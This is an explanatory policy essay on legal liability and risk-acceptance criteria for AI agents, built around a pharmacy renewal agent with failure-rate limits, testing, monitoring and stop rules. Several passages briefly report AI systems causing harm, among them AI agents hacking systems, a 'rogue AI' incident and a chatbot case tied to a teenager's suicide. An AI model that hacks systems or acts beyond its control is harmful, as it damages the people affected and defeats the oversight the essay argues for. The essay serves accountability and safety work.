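Product liability is harder to apply to rare software errors than to rare manufacturing defects. If one bottle in a million explodes, the buyer can show that it differed from the manufacturer's design. Every copy of an AI agent is the same, so a person harmed by it has to argue that the design itself is defective. In many US states, that means showing that the vendor could have used a reasonable safer design, which would probably require the vendor's test results.

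### Europe: easier claims, later duties

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive will help with this problem. Member states have to write it into national law by December 9, 2026, and it applies to products that companies put on the market after that date. The 1985 directive will still cover older products.

The new directive treats software as a product, including AI systems and software that runs in the cloud. It excludes free, open-source software not supplied commercially. A claimant has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused damage, but doesn't have to prove carelessness. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

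If a claimant presents enough evidence to make her claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court must presume a defect in any of three situations:

- The company fails to disclose the evidence.
- The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm.
- The product obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

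A court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes them excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that they are likely. The company can try to rebut any of these presumptions.

The woman could sue the vendor, and also the model developer if a defect in the model made the agent defective. Neither could use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to her. Manufacturers are also responsible for defects in updates they control, even after the sale. They may still have a defence if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge available at the time.

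The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and lost personal data. It doesn't cover discrimination or purely financial losses, so it would not have helped the Air Canada passenger with his fare. It applies mainly to companies that make and supply products. A pharmacy chain that only uses an AI agent doesn't count as its manufacturer, but might if it sold the agent under its own name or substantially modified it.

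A second EU proposal, the 2022 AI Liability Directive, would have made it easier to sue deployers. Courts could have ordered disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. If a claimant proved that a company was at fault, courts could sometimes have presumed that the fault caused the AI's harmful output. The European Commission withdrew its proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. Patients who accuse a pharmacy of using AI carelessly must therefore rely on their own country's ordinary liability rules.

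The AI Act's requirements apply before anyone is hurt. Providers of high-risk systems must build in automatic logging and human oversight, and must state in the instructions for use how accurate the system is and how they measured its accuracy. This disclosure comes closer to a published failure rate than anything the liability rules require. But the Act does not set an acceptable failure rate or provide for compensation, and a general accuracy figure may reveal little about the errors that injure people.

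The EU postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2, 2027 for systems used in areas such as hiring and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The delay also weakens the liability directive for now, because until the AI Act's high-risk rules apply, courts can't presume that a system is defective on the grounds that it broke them. Courts can still presume a defect when a system breaches other safety law.

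### The United States: one ruling and several bills

The United States has no federal law on liability for AI agents, so courts apply older rules. *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (Dickinson Wright, 2026) explains that American law treats a computer program as the user's instrument rather than as a legal agent. A company therefore can't escape liability by claiming that its software acted independently. Suppliers may be liable too. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a federal court in California let a job applicant pursue a discrimination claim against Workday, which supplied the employers' screening software.

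The best-known product liability case against an AI company concerned Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old who killed himself in 2024 after months of conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company and Google. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida let most of her claims proceed, including one that Google was liable for supplying a component of the app. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in the conversations.

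The ruling suggests that American courts may let people harmed by AI sue companies further up the supply chain. But one trial judge made it at an early stage, when the court has to assume the claimant's allegations are true, and other courts don't have to follow it. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families on undisclosed terms. No jury decided whether the app was defective or had caused Setzer's death, and the case gave other families no estimate of how often such conversations go wrong.

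The main federal computer crime law may not apply when an AI agent hacks a system, because it generally covers only people who mean to break in, and a company may not know what its agent is doing. Two lawsuits against OpenAI are testing other laws. A nonprofit is suing under California's computer fraud and unfair competition laws, and Florida's attorney general has sued both the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. OpenAI is fighting the nonprofit's suit and points out that it published a technical report on the Hugging Face attack, slowed development and held back a model.

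On October 1, 2026, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced the AI Agent Accountability Act. According to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*, it would apply parts of the computer crime law to anyone who knowingly runs an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage. Developers would face criminal and civil liability if they knew, or had reason to know, that an agent could hack and failed to implement reasonable safeguards. Without the words "had reason to know", a developer could avoid this liability by not testing. Congress had not passed the bill when Dickinson Wright published its analysis on November 9.

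The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 bill, would classify AI systems as products and let people sue developers whose lack of reasonable care harms them. *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026) reports that on October 7, 2026, a House Democrat proposed draft legislation with a similar aim.

Illinois's SB 315 relies on audits instead. An audit can narrow the gap in evidence by letting an outsider examine a developer's safety work before there is a lawsuit. It doesn't compensate anyone, and it reveals a system's failure rate only if the auditor has to check it.

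| Measure | Status in late 2026 | Gap it narrows | What it leaves open | Does it require a failure rate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | Law; covers products marketed after December 9, 2026 | Legal, evidential and organisational, for defective products | Careless use by deployers; financial loss | No, but courts can order disclosure of test results |
| EU AI Liability Directive | Withdrawn | Would have narrowed the evidential gap in claims based on fault | Harm without fault | No |
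| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Law; duties start in 2027 and 2028 | Evidential | Compensation | Accuracy figures, but no acceptable level |
| Character.AI ruling | Early ruling, then a settlement | Legal | Whether the app was defective | No |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Bill | Legal, for hacking | Other kinds of harm | Not in the published summary |

None of these measures guarantees that a liable company can pay. An insurance exclusion could leave a small vendor unable to pay a judgment against it, and the patient would again bear the loss.

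### The case against wider liability

Developers can argue that wider liability would often make the wrong company pay. They sell a general tool, while the pharmacy knows which customers have failing kidneys and can add a blood-test check. A developer that had to pay for every careless use might raise its prices for everyone or refuse to sell to pharmacies. This argument is also the best defence of the supplier contracts. It is fairly persuasive for an ordinary wrong renewal, but much weaker for a bad update, because the supplier is better placed to find the fault before thousands of patients are exposed to it.

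Reason's *Josh Hawley and Democrat Allies Target AI* (2025) argues that the AI LEAD Act and another of Hawley's bills would set back American AI and the economy. Hawley responds in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules* that companies shouldn't be able to describe their products as out of control and also avoid responsibility for the damage. He predicts that developers would train their models more carefully if they knew they would be liable. The mixed evidence from medicine and driving makes both predictions uncertain.

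Developers don't all prefer the same alternative. In 2024, Anthropic asked California legislators considering a bill on catastrophic AI risks to rely less on enforcement before harm occurred and more on holding companies responsible for catastrophes they caused.

Some scholars support safety regulation where liability works badly. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Shavell compared the two by asking who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for the harm and is likely to be sued, and what each system costs to run. Liability works better when companies understand their risks better than regulators do. It can also cost less to run, because courts have to act only after an accident. Regulation works better when the harm could exceed a company's assets or victims can't identify who injured them. Shavell concluded that the best policy usually combines the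 two.

Developers know far more about their models than any regulator does, which favours liability over rules set in advance. But a single fault could bankrupt a vendor, and many patients will never learn that an agent made the mistake, which favours rules. For the pharmacy chain, a sensible combination would be liability for scattered errors, supported by good logs, and a rule requiring staged updates to prevent a mass failure.

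A preference for regulation is a good reason to limit liability only if the regulation exists. The EU has postponed its main duties for high-risk systems, and the White House and the industry have generally favoured voluntary commitments (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). At a Senate hearing in September 2026, Senator Richard Blumenthal dismissed the White House's "morally binding" safety pledge because companies could stop being morally bound by it.

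## Setting risk acceptance criteria for an AI deployment

Disputes over who should pay are easier to settle if someone wrote down beforehand how much risk was acceptable. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 AI companies promised to set thresholds beyond which severe risks from their models would be intolerable. Most of the thresholds they published describe what a model can do and leave out how likely it is to cause harm. Researchers have proposed several ways to add that probability, mostly with catastrophes in mind, but the pharmacy chain can adapt their methods to ordinary mistakes.

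### Proposals for AI developers

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends starting with a *risk threshold*, which directly limits the likelihood and severity of a harm. For example, a company might decide that a new model may raise the yearly chance of a successful biological attack by no more than a stated amount. It would then trace the steps by which the model could contribute to an attack, estimate how capable the model would have to be to exceed the limit, and set its capability threshold there. The company would still base most decisions on the capability threshold, because capabilities are much easier to test than risks, but it would have a reason for setting it at that level.

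*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) adds a measurable requirement for safeguards. The developer first states its *risk tolerance*, the level of risk it commits not to exceed. It then pairs a *key risk indicator*, such as a test score, with a *key control indicator*, which measures how well a safeguard works. In the paper's fictional example, once a model solves 60% of the tasks in a cybersecurity benchmark, the developer must secure the model to a specified level. This requirement is meant to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year. If the developer can't meet it, it must stop development until it can.

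The time period matters as much as the percentage. Campos and colleagues also illustrate their format with a limit of 10% per year on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. If the chance stayed at 10% each year, the chance of at least one such attack in ten years would be about 65%.

In *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, a University of California, Berkeley report, Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) concentrate on leaving a margin for error. A developer could compare the threshold with the upper end of its estimate instead of the middle. Some thresholds should ignore safeguards, because users can often get around them. If anyone can download and retrain a model, the developer might set the threshold halfway to a human expert's ability. The report also covers harms that build up gradually, such as large-scale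 discrimination.

The three proposals differ most in what a developer should do when its risk estimate is unreliable. Koessler and colleagues would let the estimate inform the decision but not determine it. Campos and colleagues would hold the developer to its limit, and Raman and colleagues would make the limit more cautious. For failures that a deployer can count, a binding limit with a margin is better, because the estimate is good enough to act on. For a catastrophe that has never happened, a binding limit mostly rewards low estimates. Koessler and colleagues recognise this danger and suggest that regulators check the estimates, or that companies ask different assessors to judge each step towards the harm.

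### Who should set the limit

All three proposals give regulators the main role. Koessler and colleagues call them the most legitimate actors to define risk thresholds, but encourage companies to start experimenting now. Campos and colleagues want regulators to set the risk tolerance through a democratic process. Until that happens, they want developers to publish their own, consult the public and justify any significant departure from the norms of other industries. To control gradual, society-wide harms, Raman and colleagues would have researchers and civil society assess their severity, governments set acceptable levels, and developers keep their models within those levels.

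No major AI framework defines acceptable risk in measurable terms, according to Levy and Perl's *Bounding the Black Box* (2026). *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) explains that the Act requires providers to reduce the residual risk of high-risk systems to an acceptable level, but the Act gives no figure for that level. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute materially to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. These figures specify the severity of the harm but not its probability. SB 53 leaves developers to specify their own measurable thresholds, according to *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026).

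Two proposals from 2026 would make limits easier to compare and enforce. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) proposes a common minimum for all frontier developers, so that none can gain an advantage by adopting a weaker threshold. Companies could still set stricter ones. Levy and Perl propose that a public authority set an acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs it applies to. A statistical test would then establish whether the system passes. Their approach suits the pharmacy well because it separates the political question of how many wrong renewals society should accept from the technical question of whether the agent stays below that number.

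### A limit for the pharmacy agent

The pharmacy chain would have a financial reason to set itself a loose limit, so suppose its licensing board applies the British limits on individual risk instead. The agent causes one death a year among 500,000 customers, so each customer's yearly risk is 2 in a million. That is above the broadly acceptable level of 1 in a million and well below the limit for the public of 1 in 10,000, so the chain must reduce the risk to a level that is as low as reasonably practicable.

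The blood-test check costs $2 million a year and prevents $2.5 million of harm, so the chain has to buy it. Under the duty to reduce risk, the chain must count customers' losses whether or not it would have to pay for them. If the board defined a "grossly disproportionate" cost as more than twice the benefit, the chain would have to buy the check even if it cost $5 million a year.

To turn a limit on deaths into a failure rate, the board needs to know how often customers use the agent and how dangerous its mistakes are. The average customer renews 20 times a year, and one wrong renewal in 1,000 is fatal. If R is the highest acceptable yearly risk of death and p is the failure rate per renewal, then

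$$20 \times p \times \frac{1}{1{,}000} \le R, \quad \text{so} \quad p \le 50R$$

The possible criteria lead to very different rates:

| Criterion | Highest failure rate | Deaths a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| British limit for the public | 1 in 200 | 50 |
| No worse than the pharmacists | 3 in 10,000 | 3 |
| What the agent achieves now | 1 in 10,000 | 1 |
| What it should achieve with the check | 1 in 20,000 | 0.5 |

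The last row assumes that the check stops half of all wrong renewals, including harmless ones. The row happens to match the broadly acceptable level. The British limit would be useless on its own because it would allow the chain to cause 50 customer deaths a year, when pharmacists would cause three.

The board could therefore set a target of 1 in 20,000 and a limit of 1 in 10,000. The chain should expect to meet the target and must not launch or keep using an agent that exceeds the limit.

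The board cannot decide based on the average customer's risk alone. If only the 5,000 customers with failing kidneys could die from the agent's mistakes, one death a year would give each of them a risk of 1 in 5,000, twice the British limit. The check would reduce that risk only to the limit itself. In that case, the board should approve the agent only if pharmacists handle these customers' renewals, as described earlier.

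Bad updates need a separate limit. The one described earlier injured 100 people in a day, and at the usual ratio ten of them would die. One such update every ten years would be about a hundred times more frequent than the British criterion for large accidents allows, when that criterion is scaled in proportion to ten deaths. If the chain first sent each update to branches that handle 2% of renewals, the same fault, caught after the same nine hours, would cause 200 wrong renewals and two injuries.

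The licensing board should also consider the chain's other systems. Koessler and colleagues point out that a limit must be stricter if it covers only part of the risk. For example, American regulators once set separate limits for debris, toxic gas and blast from rocket launches, at 30 in a million each, then replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million. If the chain added a second agent to advise on side effects, and the board gave each agent the full allowance, customers could face twice the intended risk.

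### Tests before launch

By the rule of three, the chain would need 60,000 renewals without a mistake to show directly that the agent meets the target, but an agent exactly on target would pass that test only 5% of the time.

Testing whether the agent is below the limit is more practical. The chain could run the agent on 200,000 renewals and pass it if it makes at most 12 mistakes. An agent at the limit would average 20 mistakes and pass about 4% of the time, while one on target would average 10 and pass about 79% of the time. If the agent fails, the chain has to find and fix a cause before testing it again on new cases.

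The test doesn't have to put any customer at risk, because pharmacists can handle the renewals as usual while the agent makes its own decisions in the background. But the chain can't treat every disagreement as the agent's mistake, because the pharmacists would make about 60 mistakes of their own in 200,000 renewals. A second pharmacist has to settle each disagreement. Someone also has to recheck a sample of the cases in which the pharmacist and the agent agreed, because both may have made the same mistake. At two minutes per renewal, checking all 200,000 once would take about 6,700 hours.

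Ten or so mistakes are too few to estimate well how often the agent's mistakes are fatal, so the pharmacists should rate how dangerous each one could have been. If they can't rule out that the agent's mistakes are twice as dangerous as assumed, the board should leave a margin, as Raman and colleagues advise, by halving the permitted rate. The chain would then have to double the size of the test.

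### Monitoring and a stop rule

After launch, pharmacists could check a random sample of 10,000 renewals a week, about 5% of the total, before the medicines go out. This would occupy about eight of them full-time. An agent on target would make about two mistakes in every four weeks of samples. The board could require the following responses:

| What the pharmacists find | What the chain must do | Chance of a false alarm if the agent is on target | Chance of detecting a worse agent |
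|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or more mistakes in 4 weeks | Switch the agent off | 0.5% | Over 99% if it gets 4 in 10,000 wrong |
| 20 or more mistakes in 26 weeks | Investigate, and suspend the agent if it can't show that the rate is below the limit | 4% | 90% if it gets 1 in 10,000 wrong |

The first rule is for sudden changes, such as the update that raised the failure rate to 4 in 10,000. At that rate, the samples would contain about four mistakes a week and the total would reach seven in a little under two weeks, by which time the agent would probably have injured one or two people. The second rule is needed to detect a slower decline, because an agent at the limit would trigger the first rule in only about one in nine four-week periods.

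A stop rule works only if someone can take over the agent's work. Processing a week's renewals at two minutes each would take about 160 pharmacists. If the chain had dismissed them all to save money, switching off the agent would leave customers without their medicines, and managers would have a strong argument for ignoring the rule. Before approving the agent, the board should ask who would process renewals if it were switched off.

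### Accountability as a condition of approval

An agent that passes every test could still get worse without anyone being accountable for it. The board should therefore refuse approval unless the chain also meets four accountability conditions, however good the test results are.

The agent needs a named owner. Campos and colleagues recommend that a senior manager own each risk, that a different executive be responsible for challenging risk decisions, and that independent auditors check the process. At the pharmacy, the owner might be the chief pharmacist. She would need the authority to switch off the agent and a budget for checking it, because without them she could only take the blame for its failures.

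The chain also has to keep logs that let an outsider reconstruct any renewal. The logs should record the model version, the patient data the model read, the result of the blood-test check and any human decision. The chain should keep them for at least as long as a customer can sue. The board can test the logs by picking 20 old renewals at random and asking an auditor to explain each one.

The third condition is a duty to report. The chain would tell injured customers what happened. It would also send the board and the vendor its injury count and the failure rate in its weekly samples, and it has to include the number of renewals checked with that rate. The penalty for hiding an injury should be much larger than what the chain would lose by reporting it.

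Finally, the chain needs enough assets or insurance to cover the harm its suppliers won't pay for. A bad update that reached every branch could do $50 million of harm, and the supplier contracts described earlier would return at most $2 million of that. The board should also check that the chain's insurance doesn't exclude injuries caused by generative AI.

### What does not transfer

This procedure works because the pharmacy agent does one job, and the chain knows how often it does it and what can go wrong. The developer of a general-purpose model has none of these advantages:

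| | Pharmacy agent | General-purpose model |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a failure | A wrong renewal | Depends on the task |
| Exposure unit | One renewal | None that suits every use |
| Worst harm | Many patients get a wrong dose at once | Unknown, possibly a catastrophe |
| Who can add safeguards | The chain and its vendor | The developer and thousands of deployers |
| Suitable limit | A failure rate, with extra limits for groups and bad updates | Separate limits for a few severe harms, while deployers set limits for their own uses |

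An overall failure rate for a general-purpose model would combine spelling mistakes with instructions for making a weapon. Koessler and colleagues suggest that developers focus their risk thresholds on large harms that come from a single event and for which no downstream company could be held accountable instead. This division is sensible, but it leaves the pharmacy responsible for testing its own use of the model, and many small deployers can't do 6,700 hours of checking. A vendor could test once for many pharmacies, as long as their patients and records were similar.

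Deliberate misuse doesn't fit a failure rate either, and Levy and Perl exclude it from their certificate. Their method makes small random changes to an input and estimates how often the system would give a wrong answer, whereas attackers choose their changes. Anterola and colleagues instead estimate the extra harm from a model:

$$\text{extra harm} = N_1 P_1 h_1 - N_0 P_0 h_0$$

Here N is the number of attacks a year, P is the chance that each succeeds and h is the harm when one does. The first term is the harm with the model's help and the second is the harm without it. Suppose criminals attack pharmacies 1,000 times a year, succeed 2% of the time and do $100,000 of damage each time they succeed, for a total of $2 million a year. If a model helped them attack 3,000 times and succeed 4% of the time, the damage would be $12 million, so the model would add $10 million. The calculation shows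 which assumptions matter, but a developer can't measure the number of future criminals in a test.

Frequent updates make any approval expensive to maintain. The chain might run the full test only when the vendor replaces the model, and use smaller tests and a staged release for minor changes. The board would then accept some risk that a minor change had a major effect. It could also require the vendor to release updates less often, though urgent security fixes couldn't wait.

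The British limits cover only deaths, but the chain's agent also causes nine non-fatal injuries for every death. It could also cause harm without injuring anyone. If it wrongly refused renewals more often for customers who speak little English, it could meet every limit above and still treat them unfairly. The board would have to compare refusal rates between groups and set a limit for the difference. Ziosi and colleagues warn that thresholds based on a model's capabilities are poorly suited to risks to fundamental rights, and that researchers still disagree about how to express such harms in risk management terms.

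Acceptance criteria are hardest to set for catastrophes with no accident record. Limits in other industries vary too widely to settle how much risk to accept. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey in which the acceptable yearly chance of an accident with 1,000 deaths ranged from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. The risk itself is also hard to estimate. Anterola and colleagues found the evidence on biological weapons too thin to support a numerical estimate. They produced a calculation for cyberattacks but describe its inputs as illustrative. Even the existing yearly damage from cybercrime could be anywhere from $100 billion to $1 trillion.

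Developers still need a rule for these risks, and the most defensible one at present combines a capability threshold, a wide margin and a published explanation of the guesses behind it. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that phrases such as "meaningful uplift" identify a real concern but are too vague to enforce consistently. A developer can at least say in advance which test result it would count as meaningful.

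### Warnings from safety engineering

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby have spent decades assessing the safety of critical computer systems. In *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (2025), they warn that AI assurance could address the wrong risks, use techniques too weak for the risks it does address, or fail to communicate its claims to the public.

The first danger applies even to a well-tested pharmacy agent. Bloomfield and Rushby report that no accident involving a modern aircraft has come from a failure to check that the system met its safety requirements. Engineers instead made the fatal mistakes when setting those requirements, as with the 737 MAX. The chain's 200,000 test renewals could miss the same kind of mistake. If nobody thought to require the agent to ask about medicines bought elsewhere, it could pass the test and still renew a dangerous combination.

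Bloomfield and Rushby also think people often draw the boundary of a system too narrowly. The pharmacy's system includes the staff, the patient records and the way updates reach the branches, as well as the model. They cite CrowdStrike, whose faulty security update crashed computers around the world in 2024. They add that minor risks may become intolerable when an AI system repeats them on a vast scale.

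Their second concern is that developers don't understand in detail how a large model works, and therefore rely on tests of its behaviour, which "deliver very low confidence". They recommend adding a *guard*, a separate and much simpler program that checks the model's actions. Guards are useful when an answer is hard to produce but easy to check. The blood-test check could serve as a guard if it used fixed dose limits that engineers could verify line by line. A second language model would be a worse choice because the two models might fail together.

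The criticism of testing is strongest for limits such as aviation's one in a billion, which are too strict to verify by testing. But 200,000 representative renewals can provide good evidence about a limit of 1 in 10,000, even if nobody understands how the agent reaches its decisions. That evidence applies only while the agent and its customers stay much the same, so the chain also needs monitoring and a guard.

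### Do AI thresholds weaken existing standards?

In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) object more broadly that AI companies and some AI safety organisations have exploited the lack of agreed limits to choose their own. In their view, these groups use terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" with weaker meanings than safety engineers gave them, and cite an arms race with China to justify lower standards. Khlaaf and Myers West draw on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who helped found modern risk analysis. Starr held that in a democracy, a technologist's role ends with measuring the risk, and society decides whether to accept it.

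*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives an illustrative example in which an organisation sets its own risk threshold at 0.25, estimates its system's risk score at 0.18 and concludes that the system is acceptable. Neither number has a unit, so nobody outside the organisation could tell how many people the system might hurt.

Supporters of AI thresholds can reply that they also want public authorities to decide, as Koessler, Campos, Raman and their colleagues all say. Campos and colleagues would also require developers to justify any limit weaker than those used in other industries. This answers the objection in principle, but in practice all three proposals rely on developers to act before regulators do, and a temporary limit that suits the industry may be hard to replace.

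Supporters can also point out that the older standards don't cover everything. Khlaaf and Myers West write mainly about military and other safety-critical systems, where limits already exist. A language model inside an aircraft or a reactor should have to meet the same limit as any other component. But no aviation or nuclear standard specifies how much a chatbot may increase the chance of a biological attack, so someone has to write a new limit.

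Khlaaf and Myers West also reject human performance as the measure of acceptable risk, because AI systems fail in different and less predictable ways than people do. This is a good reason not to approve a system just because it beats the human average, but it doesn't justify ignoring the comparison at the pharmacy, where keeping the pharmacists would mean 20 more injuries a year. The board can make the pharmacists' rate one of several minimum conditions and still require the blood-test check, which it would not have had to buy if matching the pharmacists were enough.
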